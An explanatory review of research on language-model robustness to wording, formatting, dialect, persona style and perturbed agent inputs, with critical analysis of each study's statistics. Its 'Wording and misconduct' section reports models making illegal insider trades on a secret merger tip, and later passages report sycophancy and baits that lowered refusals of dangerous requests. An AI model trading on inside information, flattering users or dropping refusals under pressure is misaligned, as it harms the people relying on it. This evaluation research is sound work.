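Where a judge has marked the same answers, most of the very large gaps between instruction templates disappear. This casts doubt on similar gaps that no judge has checked, including GPT-4o's gap of 45.6 points. Scoring may also explain part of Llama 3.1 8B's drop in score when Brittlebench pads its prompts, and part of GPT-OSS-120B's variation across dates.

Scoring errors explain much less of the drops on reworded MMLU questions. Both versions required a single-letter answer, so a marking program has no obvious reason to miss more correct answers in one of them. Scoring errors seem to explain part of the losses from typos. In Brittlebench, Claude Opus 4.5's loss shrank but did not disappear when the researchers excluded unreadable replies.

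Graders test code by running it rather than by matching words, yet HumanEval scores still shifted with the date and fell sharply with typos. A grader can fail to extract the code from a reply, but a program that doesn't run is useless to the person who asked for it.

Even a pure formatting failure can matter outside a benchmark. A person will understand "I have chosen option B", but an app that searches for "Answer: B" may fail to find the answer. For a company building such an app, rigid matching may give the more relevant score, provided the benchmark uses the same search pattern as the app.

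## Ten 2026 models as agents, and whether capability brings robustness

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as file readers and calendars, and reads the result of each step before taking the next. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models as agents, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5. All ten did worse when the researchers altered their inputs. More capable models tended to lose a smaller share of their score, but the relationship was weak and may be due to chance. These losses are not directly comparable to those caused by typos or dates, because many of the changes removed information or made it false.

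### Missing, redundant and incorrect information

Xu and colleagues used 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers professional work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon covers long tasks that involve several software applications. They altered four parts of each task, one at a time: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from an earlier conversation, and the descriptions of the tools. They altered each part in three ways, which gave twelve changed versions of every task. The table shows their examples for a programming task.

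| Target | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Leaves out how long to store some data | Adds an earlier, unrelated request | Names the "release" version of the code instead of "main" |
| Procedures | Leave out a required approval | Keep an obsolete process beside the current one | Say to merge before testing instead of after |
| Carried-over context | Drops an error report needed for the diagnosis | Adds discussion of another project | Links a setting to the wrong part of the program |
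| Tool descriptions | Hide a required input | List duplicate names for one operation | Give a name that differs slightly from the real one |

The redundant changes come closest to preserving meaning, since they are supposed to keep every true fact. The changes that remove a detail can make a task impossible to finish as written, so the agent may have to ask a simulated user for it. The incorrect changes are the hardest to judge, because an agent that edits the "release" version as the user asked still fails if the answer key lists "main". Xu and colleagues had a second language model reject any change that made a different answer correct, but applied strictly, that rule would exclude their own example.

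In one banking task, the agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition adds. The answer is the difference between two multiples, 17.1 and 4.5, times the target company's earnings of $466 million, or $5,871.6 million. The researchers deleted the 17.1 from the notes carried over from an earlier conversation. The number still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open, and the agent could also have asked for it. Instead, it multiplied 4.5 by $466 million and answered $2,097 million. This is a serious failure to notice missing information, which is a different problem from being thrown off by an irrelevant change.

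### Clean scores and relative drops

The table lists the models by their score on a general capability index, explained below.

| Model | Capability index | APEX-Agents, clean | APEX-Agents, relative drop | Toolathlon, clean | Toolathlon, relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 81.0% | 15.8% | 32.0% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61 | 85.5% | 5.7% | 34.0% | 12.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 40.0% | 2.5% | 32.0% | 28.1% |
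| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 64.0% | 43.1% | 12.0% | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 84.0% | 4.4% | 32.0% | 24.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 72.0% | 27.4% | 16.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 88.0% | 46.6% | 28.0% | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45 | 68.0% | 14.1% | 24.0% | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 42 | 64.0% | 15.5% | 16.0% | 48.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 56.0% | 40.5% | 24.0% | 22.1% |

The average score fell from 70.3% to 55.0% on APEX-Agents and from 25.0% to 18.4% on Toolathlon.

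Xu and colleagues broke down results by type of change for only five of the models, which did not include GPT-5.6-Sol or Claude Opus 5. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other change. Much of the loss there may therefore come from agents that guess instead of asking. On APEX-Agents, adding redundant information did the most damage, so models also lost performance when they still had the facts they needed.

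Small edits can do as much harm as large ones. Hunyuan-3-High's success rate fell by 21.1 points when the researchers rewrote a tool's description and by 5.3 points when they removed a tool. Xu and colleagues suggest that a false description produces no error message, so the agent gets no sign that anything is wrong. This explanation is plausible, but each figure comes from only 19 edits, so the drops amount to net losses of four successes and one success.

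### Capability index against clean score

The index comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, and combines nine evaluations, including GPQA and tests of coding and banking work. Xu and colleagues compared each model's index score with its relative drop and found a weak positive association between capability and robustness on both benchmarks. They reassigned the scores at random 100,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce an association as strong. Neither association was statistically significant.

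The published scores give a rank correlation of about 0.30 on APEX-Agents and 0.36 on Toolathlon. With ten models, the correlation would have to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so this test could easily miss a moderate relationship. The results for the three models with the highest index scores show some sign of one. Those models lost an average of 8% on APEX-Agents and 17% on Toolathlon, compared with 27% and 35% for the other seven.

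The answer changes if "stronger" means a higher clean score on the same tasks. In this table, a positive number means stronger models lost a smaller share.

| Measure of strength | APEX-Agents | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| Capability index | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Clean score on the same tasks | −0.13 | 0.77 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K3 account for much of the contrast on APEX-Agents. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest clean score and the largest relative drop, although it ranked seventh on the index. Kimi-K3 had the lowest clean score and the smallest drop, but ranked third on the index. Their clean scores fit the pattern in the reworded MMLU exam, where higher-scoring models tended to lose more, but their index ranks fit the opposite pattern. Without DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the correlation of −0.13 becomes 0.20, and without either model it becomes 0.72.

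The figure for Toolathlon is high because models with low clean scores tended to lose a larger share of them. The absolute drops were all between 3.7 and 9.0 points, while clean scores ranged from 12% to 34%.

Models with similar capability can differ in robustness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on the index, but on APEX-Agents Pro dropped 4.4% and Flash dropped 46.6%. The index scores may also come from slightly different models from the ones tested, because Xu and colleagues used the highest published score for each model family, often at maximum reasoning effort.

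### What 25 tasks can establish

The experiment is large enough to show that the changes hurt performance, since all ten models did worse on both benchmarks. Some gaps between models are too wide to dismiss, such as the one between GPT-5.6-Sol and Qwen3.8-Max on APEX-Agents. But on Toolathlon, the drops for GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 are one percentage point apart, which is too close to tell which model is more robust.

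The clean score is the weakest part of the comparison because the study's protocol allowed only one run of each of the 25 original tasks, while each model attempted 300 changed versions per benchmark. Qwen3.8-Max passed three of the original Toolathlon tasks and 7.1% of the changed versions, a relative drop of 40.8%. If it had passed one fewer original task, the drop would have been 11%, and if it had passed one more, 56%. Noise of this size may partly explain why the models' robustness rankings on the two benchmarks were almost uncorrelated (about 0.05).

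The largest drop in the study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fall from 88.0% on the original APEX-Agents tasks to 47.0% on the changed versions, also conflicts with another of the study's results. Xu and colleagues examined all 30 cases in which the model passed the original task and failed a changed version, and only ten came from APEX-Agents. The 88.0% score suggests that the model passed 22 of the 25 original tasks, and those 22 tasks have 264 changed versions. If the model failed only ten of those, it would have passed at least 254 of all 300 changed versions, or about 85%. The other 20 failures came from Toolathlon and are consistent with that benchmark's scores.

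Partial credit might explain some of the discrepancy. According to *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a grader for APEX-Agents can either give an answer partial credit for the share of criteria it meets or pass it only if it meets all of them. Xu and colleagues say they used partial credit. But eight of the ten clean scores are exact multiples of 4%, as they would be if each of the 25 tasks were graded pass or fail. The exceptions are GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, so the study may not have scored all the models in the same way. Until someone resolves this, DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a poor example of a high scorer that collapses.

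The 25 tasks may not represent the full benchmarks either. Xu and colleagues describe their APEX-Agents tasks as the complete set, but Vidgen, Mann and colleagues published 480 in *APEX-Agents* (2026), and the best model they tested scored 24.0%. Newer models should do better, but an average of 70% suggests that the tasks were easier or the scoring more lenient. Toolathlon has 108 tasks (*The Tool Decathlon*, 2025), and Xu and colleagues kept the 25 where every run finished within their computing budget. This selection would favour easier tasks if difficult ones were less likely to finish, although the low clean scores on Toolathlon give no sign of this.

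In 27 of the 30 failures the researchers examined, the agent's written reasoning contained no hint that anything might be wrong. In 13, the first mistake was to accept a corrupted value and carry it forward. These figures cover only one model's failures, so they do not show how often agents notice a bad input and recover.

### Other tests of agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing wording alone. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each task five times in the way people often type, with abbreviations, fragments and typos, and tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Most frontier models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA, which involves open-ended web research. The researchers suggest that τ-bench allows few valid actions, which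 limits the harm from a misreading, while on GAIA a misreading can send the agent on a completely different search.

Larger models were generally more robust in this study, and the newest frontier models showed modest improvements. Smaller models were often at least as consistent when the prompt stayed the same, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a task. The τ-bench results cover only 26 tasks, and the robustness score ignores any improvement after rewording, so chance differences can only lower it. Some rewordings also changed the difficulty. For example, one question was about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a reworded version named Paris instead.

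Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models in *AgentNoiseBench* with confusing user messages and faulty tool results, and accuracy fell by an average of 20.8%. They conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, because reasoning models often mistake noise for useful information and reason from it.

In their own results, reasoning helped most models on at least one benchmark. They ran seven models with and without reasoning on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and five lost a smaller share of their score to faulty tool results with reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5's loss fell from 32% to 22%. The researchers had also tuned the noise to disrupt a strong reference model, giving OpenAI's o3 as the example, yet o3 lost the smallest share of any model in this test (19%). On the search tasks, reasoning had no consistent effect.

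How much capability helps probably depends on the kind of disturbance. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) tested models by inserting faults into their step-by-step reasoning. A tenfold increase in model size raised the robustness score by 0.194 for arithmetic errors but by only 0.006 for unnecessary steps, which small models already handled well. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested ten small models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters and found that size poorly predicted how much accuracy varied between prompts.

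### Wording and misconduct

A change of wording can also affect whether a model behaves badly. Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) tested this in *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, using a published scenario in which the model trades stocks for a struggling company and receives a secret tip about a merger. Trading on the tip would be illegal. They wrote 36 variants with different names, punctuation or phrasing and ran each 300 times on seven models.

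Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B refused to make the trade. DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 3.2 24B and Qwen3-235B all made it in some runs. For three of these four, the violation rate was 0% with one wording and between 70% and 88% with another. The company's name also affected the results, with Llama breaking the law in 43.0% of runs at "Meridian Partners" and 88.3% at "Phoenix Asset Management". With 300 runs for each name, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about eight points.

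Safety training seems to explain which models refused better than capability does. GPT-OSS-120B's exam scores in the tests described earlier varied more with the date than any other model's, but it refused to trade under every wording. A model can evidently be sensitive in one respect and steady in another. Constant refusal also does not show that these models would be steady in a scenario where they sometimes misbehave, because it leaves no variation to measure.

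*Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, a later paper from the same research group, the Aithos Foundation, tested 200 more rewordings, 100 times each. Claude Sonnet 4 again never made the trade. Llama 3.3 made it in more than 85% of runs with the published wording but in only 1% with much shorter versions. Qwen 3 made it in 0% of runs with much shorter versions and about 30% with slightly shorter ones.

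The group suspects that the scenario had entered the models' training data and that its familiar wording triggers the bad behaviour. If so, contamination makes these models look worse instead of better. But shortening a scenario can also remove some of the pressure to break the law. The high rate under the name "Phoenix Asset Management" shows that Llama's behaviour did not depend on the exact published text.

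A five-day research project in 2026 tested 14 models for a link between capability and this kind of sensitivity: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V3, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-235B, Llama 4 Maverick, and the 70B and 8B versions of Llama 3.1. Presenting a question as hypothetical made the models more sycophantic (more inclined to tell users what they want to hear). The increase was smaller in models that scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, another general measure of capability.

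This is weak evidence that capability brings robustness. The sycophancy test used only three base questions, with four runs of each rewording, and the least capable Llama models accounted for most of the trend. The researchers tried 26 rewordings on three tests, so a few striking patterns would probably appear by chance. A hypothetical question may also deserve a different answer from a real one. For the other rewordings, the researchers found no clear link between a model's capability and how much its behaviour changed.

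## The same questions in 1,200 writing styles

Two people can word the same question in entirely different ways, with differences that go well beyond typos and synonyms. To test the effect, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, had language models rewrite benchmark questions in the styles of 1,200 imaginary people, then tested ten open-weight models with up to 109 billion parameters. Scores were up to 38% lower with the worst-scoring styles than with the best-scoring ones. The strongest models mostly kept their rank across styles, but the largest were no more robust than the rest. The generated styles are a poor guide to how real groups write, and tests with real writers differ on which groups get worse results.

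### From a persona to a score

A persona is a short description of a character for a language model to play. Truong and colleagues chose 100 from a large public collection, including a museum educator who runs wine and art workshops and a die-hard fan of the band Jethro Tull. They made twelve versions of each persona, adding one attribute to each version: a native language (Chinese, English or Spanish), a level of education (less than high school, high school or college), an age (teenager, adult or elderly) or a gender or sexual identity (male, female or LGBTQ+). They did not describe how any persona writes, so the models had to infer it.

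The questions came from three benchmarks. CoQA has passages with 10 to 25 short-answer questions each, CosmosQA has four-option questions about everyday situations, and DS-1000 has data-analysis problems to solve in Python. Two models, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, each rewrote the texts in the personas' words, with instructions to keep the key information, add nothing and stay understandable. The published figures are for Gemma, which refused to rewrite 21% of the CosmosQA texts and 10% of the DS-1000 texts.

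The second step checked that each rewritten text still contained the answers to its questions. For each question, Gemma received the text, the question and the correct answer, and judged whether the answer followed from the text. A rewritten text stayed in the experiment if at least 75% of its questions passed.

Easy questions may survive this filter more often than hard ones, which would raise a model's score even if the model had not improved. Suppose a benchmark is half easy and half hard, and a model answers 90% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones, for a score of 65%. If 80% of the surviving questions are easy, its score rises to 80%. The researchers therefore sorted the original questions into ten groups by difficulty and weighted each group by its share of the original benchmark, which in this example brings the score back to 65%.

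Finally, they compared each score with the score on a rewrite in Standard American English, the variety used in schools and official documents. Gemma wrote this version too, playing a person who knows that variety well. Any rewrite can damage a question, so comparing two rewrites should isolate the effect of style. But this works only if Gemma keeps as much detail when it plays someone with little schooling as when it plays a fluent writer.

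### What the percentages compare

The headline figures compare the highest-scoring quarter of personas with the lowest-scoring quarter. Truong and colleagues express each quarter's average score as a percentage change from the score on the Standard American English rewrite. The table gives the largest gap for any model, alongside Qwen3 32B's actual scores.

| Benchmark | Largest gap, any model | Qwen3 32B, best-served quarter | Qwen3 32B, worst-served quarter | Qwen3 32B, relative loss |
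|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 23% | 0.14 | 0.12 | 14% |
| CosmosQA | 11% | 78% | 73% | 6% |
| DS-1000 | 38% | 18% | 12% | 33% |

The paper's main text calls similar gaps "percentage points", but they must be relative changes. Qwen3 32B's DS-1000 score fell by a third, or only 6 points. The CoQA scores measure how similar an answer is to the reference answer, with 1 as a perfect match. Even with the original wording, they reached only about 0.35, so the measure may have penalised correct answers that were worded differently.

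The researchers selected the best and worst quarters by their scores, which guarantees a gap between them, as it did for the best and worst dates of a year. Even if the scores varied only by chance, under a normal distribution the best quarter's average would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the worst quarter's.

Agreement between models is better evidence of a real effect. On CoQA, a persona that lowered one model's score usually lowered the others' too, with an average correlation of 0.84. The average correlation was 0.44 on DS-1000 but only 0.07 on CosmosQA, so much of the 11% gap on CosmosQA may be due to chance or specific to individual models.

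However, all ten models read the same rewrites, so they would also agree if the rewrites for some personas had lost more information. In one printed example, the original CoQA passage says that a neighbour named Nicole bought the house next door "last October" and is now in Shanghai. The rewrite omits her name and says she bought the house "a while back" and is in China. A question about any of these details would have lost its answer, but the 75% rule could still let it through. Truong and colleagues also tried keeping only the questions that passed individually and found no meaningful difference, which is good evidence against this problem if the checker was reliable. But in a trial with 77 deliberately altered answers, Gemma wrongly accepted 13%, while Qwen3 32B accepted none.

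The researchers call their score drops a lower bound, because adding texts on which Gemma and Qwen disagreed made the results worse about 88% of the time. But those texts are also the most likely to have lost the answer, so lower scores on them are weak evidence that style matters.

Lost detail is a particular concern on DS-1000, which had the largest gap. A programming problem can depend on an exact column name, which a rewriter can easily drop when rephrasing. *Substance Beats Style* (2024) examined prompts that beginning students had written for coding tasks and found that the information in a prompt mattered more than its wording. Only a handful of the prompts that contained every necessary fact failed.

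### The styles that did badly

Fourteen personas were among the quarter with the worst results for at least six of the ten models on all three benchmarks. In the published list, eight have less than a high school education, five are elderly, and one is a native English speaker from a small town who has not travelled much. (The paper's text gives nine and four for the first two groups.) Each of these attributes belongs to one persona in twelve, so a random list of fourteen would contain about one persona with each. The list includes a restaurateur, a museum educator and a basketball player, so the other parts of the descriptions seem to have mattered less. Nobody on the list is a native speaker of Chinese or Spanish.

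On CoQA, the personas with the lowest scores wrote at about an eighth-grade reading level and used more verbs and hedging words, such as "may" and "roughly". Those with the highest scores wrote at about an eleventh- or twelfth-grade level and used more nouns. Truong and colleagues suggest that training has made models favour formal writing. But the original CoQA passages are at about a ninth-grade level and contain more hedging than the lowest-scoring personas' versions, and scores on them still reached 0.35, so simple, hesitant prose is unlikely to be the whole cause.

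### Ranks and drops among the larger models

Most models moved only one or two places in the ranking when the researchers switched from the original questions to the styles that models handled worst, and the best models usually stayed at the top. The ten models differed widely in ability, so a moderate drop in score could rarely change their order.

On CoQA, scores for the two largest models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout, varied by more than 45% across the personas, while scores for five smaller models varied less. Scout did badly with nearly all of the fourteen worst personas, and with more of them than the older Llama 3 8B did. Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, was the most stable across the three benchmarks. These results are evidence against the idea that larger models are more robust, but they do not establish that larger models are less robust.

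Truong and colleagues also simulated a more crowded public leaderboard for DS-1000, where a model could fall 19 places or rise 14 depending on the styles. The simulation changes only that model's score. If the other models answered the same rewritten questions, most of the movement in rank could disappear.

### Whether the personas stand for people

Language models, rather than people from the groups named, wrote the texts for the 1,200 personas. Gemma wrote the texts behind the published figures, so the "elderly" results show how models handle Gemma's idea of how an elderly person writes. That idea may be a stereotype, and using 100 elderly personas does not correct it because Gemma wrote the texts for all of them. Qwen's rewrites reduce the risk that the results reflect one model's quirks, but the two models may share the same stereotypes.

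Model-written text also generally differs from human writing. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reviews studies in which model-written text had a less varied vocabulary and a more positive tone, and in which even light editing by a model changed a text's meaning. Truong and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.66 between numerical representations of different versions of the same text, and take this as a sign of varied style. But this measure also depends on content, so some of the variation may be in meaning.

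The researchers anticipate the objection about stereotypes. They reply that the personas are a tool for producing varied text, and that the results concern models' own assumptions about how people write. They recommend using human-written data when it is available and call for experiments with people.

This is a fair defence of the method as a cheap way to find texts that models handle badly, but it doesn't support conclusions about which users a model works worst for. Yet the paper also advises companies to choose models with their target users in mind, which requires evidence from those users.

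### Questions rewritten by dialect speakers

The best evidence of this kind concerns African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar and idioms. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReDial, a benchmark of 1,216 questions on programming, logic, mathematics and planning that 13 hired speakers rewrote in AAVE. Other speakers checked that the rewrites sounded natural, and non-speakers checked that they kept the essential information.

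Almost every model did worse on the AAVE versions. OpenAI's o1, the strongest, fell from 89.2% to 86.6%, and GPT-4o fell from 83.2% to 71.6%. About 9 of the 11.6 points GPT-4o lost came from planning questions, where its score dropped from 78% to 31%. With instructions to reason step by step, its overall loss shrank to 4.3 points.

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) repeated the test on newer models, using 1,200 of the questions in multiple-choice format. The table gives the results when the models reasoned step by step. The last two columns are calculated from the scores.

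| Model | Standard English | AAVE | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Rise in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, larger version | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 | 4.8% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 | 3.4% | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 3.4 | 3.8% | 35% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 | 1.8% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 | 5.9% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 | 2.4% | 5% |
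| Gemma 3 12B | 63.9% | 59.7% | 4.2 | 6.6% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 | 10.3% | 13% |

Stronger models did not consistently lose more or fewer points than weaker ones. The larger Llama and Gemma models lost less than the smaller ones, while the larger Qwen model lost almost three times as much as the 8B version. The three highest scorers had the largest proportional rises in errors because they made so few to begin with.

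GPT-5.5's drop in accuracy is small but unlikely to be due to chance. It made 144 errors in AAVE and 107 in the other version, a difference of about 37. At most 251 results can have changed between right and wrong, so McNemar's test statistic is at least 37²/251, or about 5.5, which is above the usual significance threshold of 3.84.

Damaged questions could still explain GPT-5.5's whole loss if between 3% and 5% of the rewrites had lost something essential. Lin and colleagues' checks make this less likely, but they couldn't rule out every ambiguity. In some programming tasks, for example, GPT-4o read "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general statement and missed the instruction to use that name.

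Typos seem to do less harm than dialect. Lin and colleagues added typos to the standard questions until the text was as hard for the models to predict as AAVE, and the larger models still did worse on AAVE. Inserting typical AAVE grammar by rule also lowered scores less than AAVE speakers' own rewrites did, so artificial versions of a style can understate a problem as well as exaggerate it.

Unusual tokens, a likely cause of losses from typos, do not seem to be the main cause here. Yang made nine smaller models read the questions one character at a time, so that dialect spellings no longer produced unusual tokens. The accuracy gap widened for five models and narrowed for four.

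### Customers and second-language writers

Rewriting a fixed question leaves out much of what people do when they ask for help. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in four countries carry out shopping tasks, such as returning an order, by chatting with a GPT-4o agent. They mainly wanted to compare these people with users simulated by a language model. Each person received four of 18 tasks, and most groups had about 40 people.

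The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of AAVE. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 18 to 34, success rates were 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, and the differences between countries were not significant.

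These results conflict with the finding that "elderly" styles do badly. Among speakers of Standard American English, people over 55 did slightly better than those aged 18 to 34 (52.1% against 49.2%). Older AAVE speakers did worse than younger ones (33.4% against 41.0%), but the older group had only 22 people.

Wording also doesn't fully explain the 11-point dialect gap. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and attributed 62% of the failures to the user, for example because of a misunderstanding or an incomplete request, and about a quarter to the agent. Teaching the model more dialect might therefore not close the gap, though a company would still want to know that some customers get less from its product.

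The measured gaps are smaller and less consistent for second-language writers. For *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) collected 12,519 prompts from 124 native and non-native English speakers. On questions with an objective answer, GPT-4o scored 94% for native speakers and 93% for non-native speakers. At predicting the star rating a food reviewer intended, it scored 77% for native speakers and 84% for non-native speakers. Models tended to rate native speakers' reviews as more positive than the writers intended.

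Reusens and colleagues conclude that the larger model in each family was more sensitive, because only the larger GPT and Claude models had a significant gap on the objective questions. But GPT-3.5's gap was also about one point (82% against 81%), so the evidence for a difference between the models is weak. Most of the writers rated their English C1 or C2, the two highest levels on the European scale, so the study provides little evidence about people who struggle with the language.

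*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) covers a wider range of fluency, though with artificial text. A model translated real Chinese requests for help with writing into English at four levels of proficiency, and 34 open-weight models responded to 5,000 of the translations. Fluency had five dimensions, from content and organisation to spelling and punctuation. Improving one dimension by one level raised response quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Going from the lowest level to the highest in one dimension would therefore add less than half a point.

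The models rarely copied spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers, but requests with weaker content, organisation or vocabulary received answers with the same weaknesses. Missing information may explain part of this, because a low score for content means the writer developed the idea less fully. A request for a cover letter in broken English that lists the writer's experience gives the model more information than a fluent request that leaves it out.

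## Testing a model for consistency and fairness across its users

A stable average score doesn't show that a model is consistent, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If a change to the prompt turns 40 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and 38 from wrong to right, the score falls by only 0.2 percentage points, although 78 answers have changed and the 40 people who now get a wrong answer are worse off.

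Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found this pattern in eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They put 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of benchmark questions, as a crude stand-in for the irrelevant documents and search results that often fill a model's input. They asked each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it (ten different texts, used twice each) to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly in each condition.

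They measure instability as the average size of the change in that chance, whatever its direction. If one question goes from 90% to 60% and another from 40% to 70%, the average change is zero but the instability is 30 points. A second measure, worst-tail degradation, is the average fall among the tenth of questions with the largest falls. The table gives the results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with changes in percentage points.

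| Model | Score without extra text | Average change | Instability | Fall in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.4% | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
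| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |

Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of each probability, so both measures would be above zero even if the extra text did nothing. To correct for this, the researchers simulated experiments using only the answers given without extra text, and subtracted the average result from each measure. This lowered GPT-5.5's instability from 4.6 points to 2.4, so nearly half of the apparent instability was due to chance.

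GPT-4.1's average did not change, but its score on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by almost 20 points. Other averages did change. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 on GPQA. The instability figures may understate the change a single user would see, because the researchers averaged over the ten texts before measuring it. If one text helps with a question and another hurts, the two effects cancel.

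The affected questions differed from model to model. The correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00 on MMLU-Pro. Noise doesn't explain this, since the changes in one half of a model's runs correlated well with those in the other half (0.73 on average). A tester therefore can't assume that questions that are fragile for one model will be fragile for another. Results were no more likely to change on ambiguous questions than on clear ones, although they changed somewhat more on questions where a model was already unsure.

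Most of these tests used no reasoning, or as little as the model allowed. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro decreased from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and the drop in its worst tenth shrank from 19.7 to 6.4 points. A little reasoning helped GPT-5.4 in the same way, but more reasoning did not remove the remaining failures.

Training that improves a model's score can also make it less stable. After Google's Gemma 4 12B was trained as an assistant, its MMLU score rose from 58.5% to 78.5%, but the fall in its worst tenth also grew, from 24.5 to 40.7 points.

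### Simulated users and baits

*StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds context that, unlike made-up words, gives the model information about the person asking. A language model plays users with one of 18 first languages, a high or low level of education, an assertive or tentative style and, in some cases, a stated insurance status. An assertive user might open with "Straight to the point", and a tentative one with "Sorry to bother you". After a short conversation, the user asks the benchmark question.

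The researchers also tested four baits: a wrong answer suggested after the question, a false statement before it, a simple "Are you sure?", and a remark on the same topic that doesn't help with the answer.

They report a flip rate, which is the share of all questions whose result changes in either direction, and a degradation rate, which is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a bait turns 12 of those answers wrong and six of the other 20 right. The flip rate is 18%, the degradation rate is 15% (12 out of 80), and the score falls by six points.

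The models tested were three sizes of GPT-5, three sizes of Mistral, and several Gemini models from the 2.5 and 3 series. On HealthBench, a set of questions from patients and medical staff, simulated users caused degradation rates of up to about 17%. The most harmful bait, the unhelpful remark, caused a degradation rate of 27.2%. On StrongReject, a set of dangerous requests that a model should refuse, simulated users caused degradation rates of 2.5% to 12.5%, and the baits caused rates of up to 12.5%.

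Larger models generally scored higher with and without the added context, and the GPT-5 models beat the Gemini models on every benchmark. OpenAI created HealthBench, and Kondrup and colleagues note that this may have helped its models on that benchmark. Mistral was the exception, as its largest model was less stable than its two smaller ones.

These rates are hard to interpret because some answers would have changed even with an identical prompt. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, then 10% of the answers it first gets right will be wrong the next time. The researchers averaged their results over five runs, but they give no degradation rate for repeating the original questions, so a rate of 10% could be mostly noise.

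Kondrup and colleagues also did not include a comparison with a conversation that revealed nothing about the user. They acknowledge that the losses could come from the user's apparent background, the longer conversation, or both. They leave open whether some languages or styles fared worse than others, so the results show that context can change answers but not which users get worse ones.

The safety results are the least certain. An automatic check found that only 35% of the altered StrongReject requests kept their original task, compared with 93% to 100% on the other benchmarks. The researchers attribute this partly to the checking model's refusal to handle dangerous requests. The health and safety tests also used samples of just 100 questions each.

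### Separating unfairness from noise

A model is counterfactually fair if it treats a request the same way when only the user's identity or style changes. Kusner and colleagues originally defined the idea in terms of cause and effect, so that a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Testers of language models usually check only whether two nearly identical prompts get the same result. For example, *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) used prompts with slots for the user's age, gender and nationality, followed by a fixed task description.

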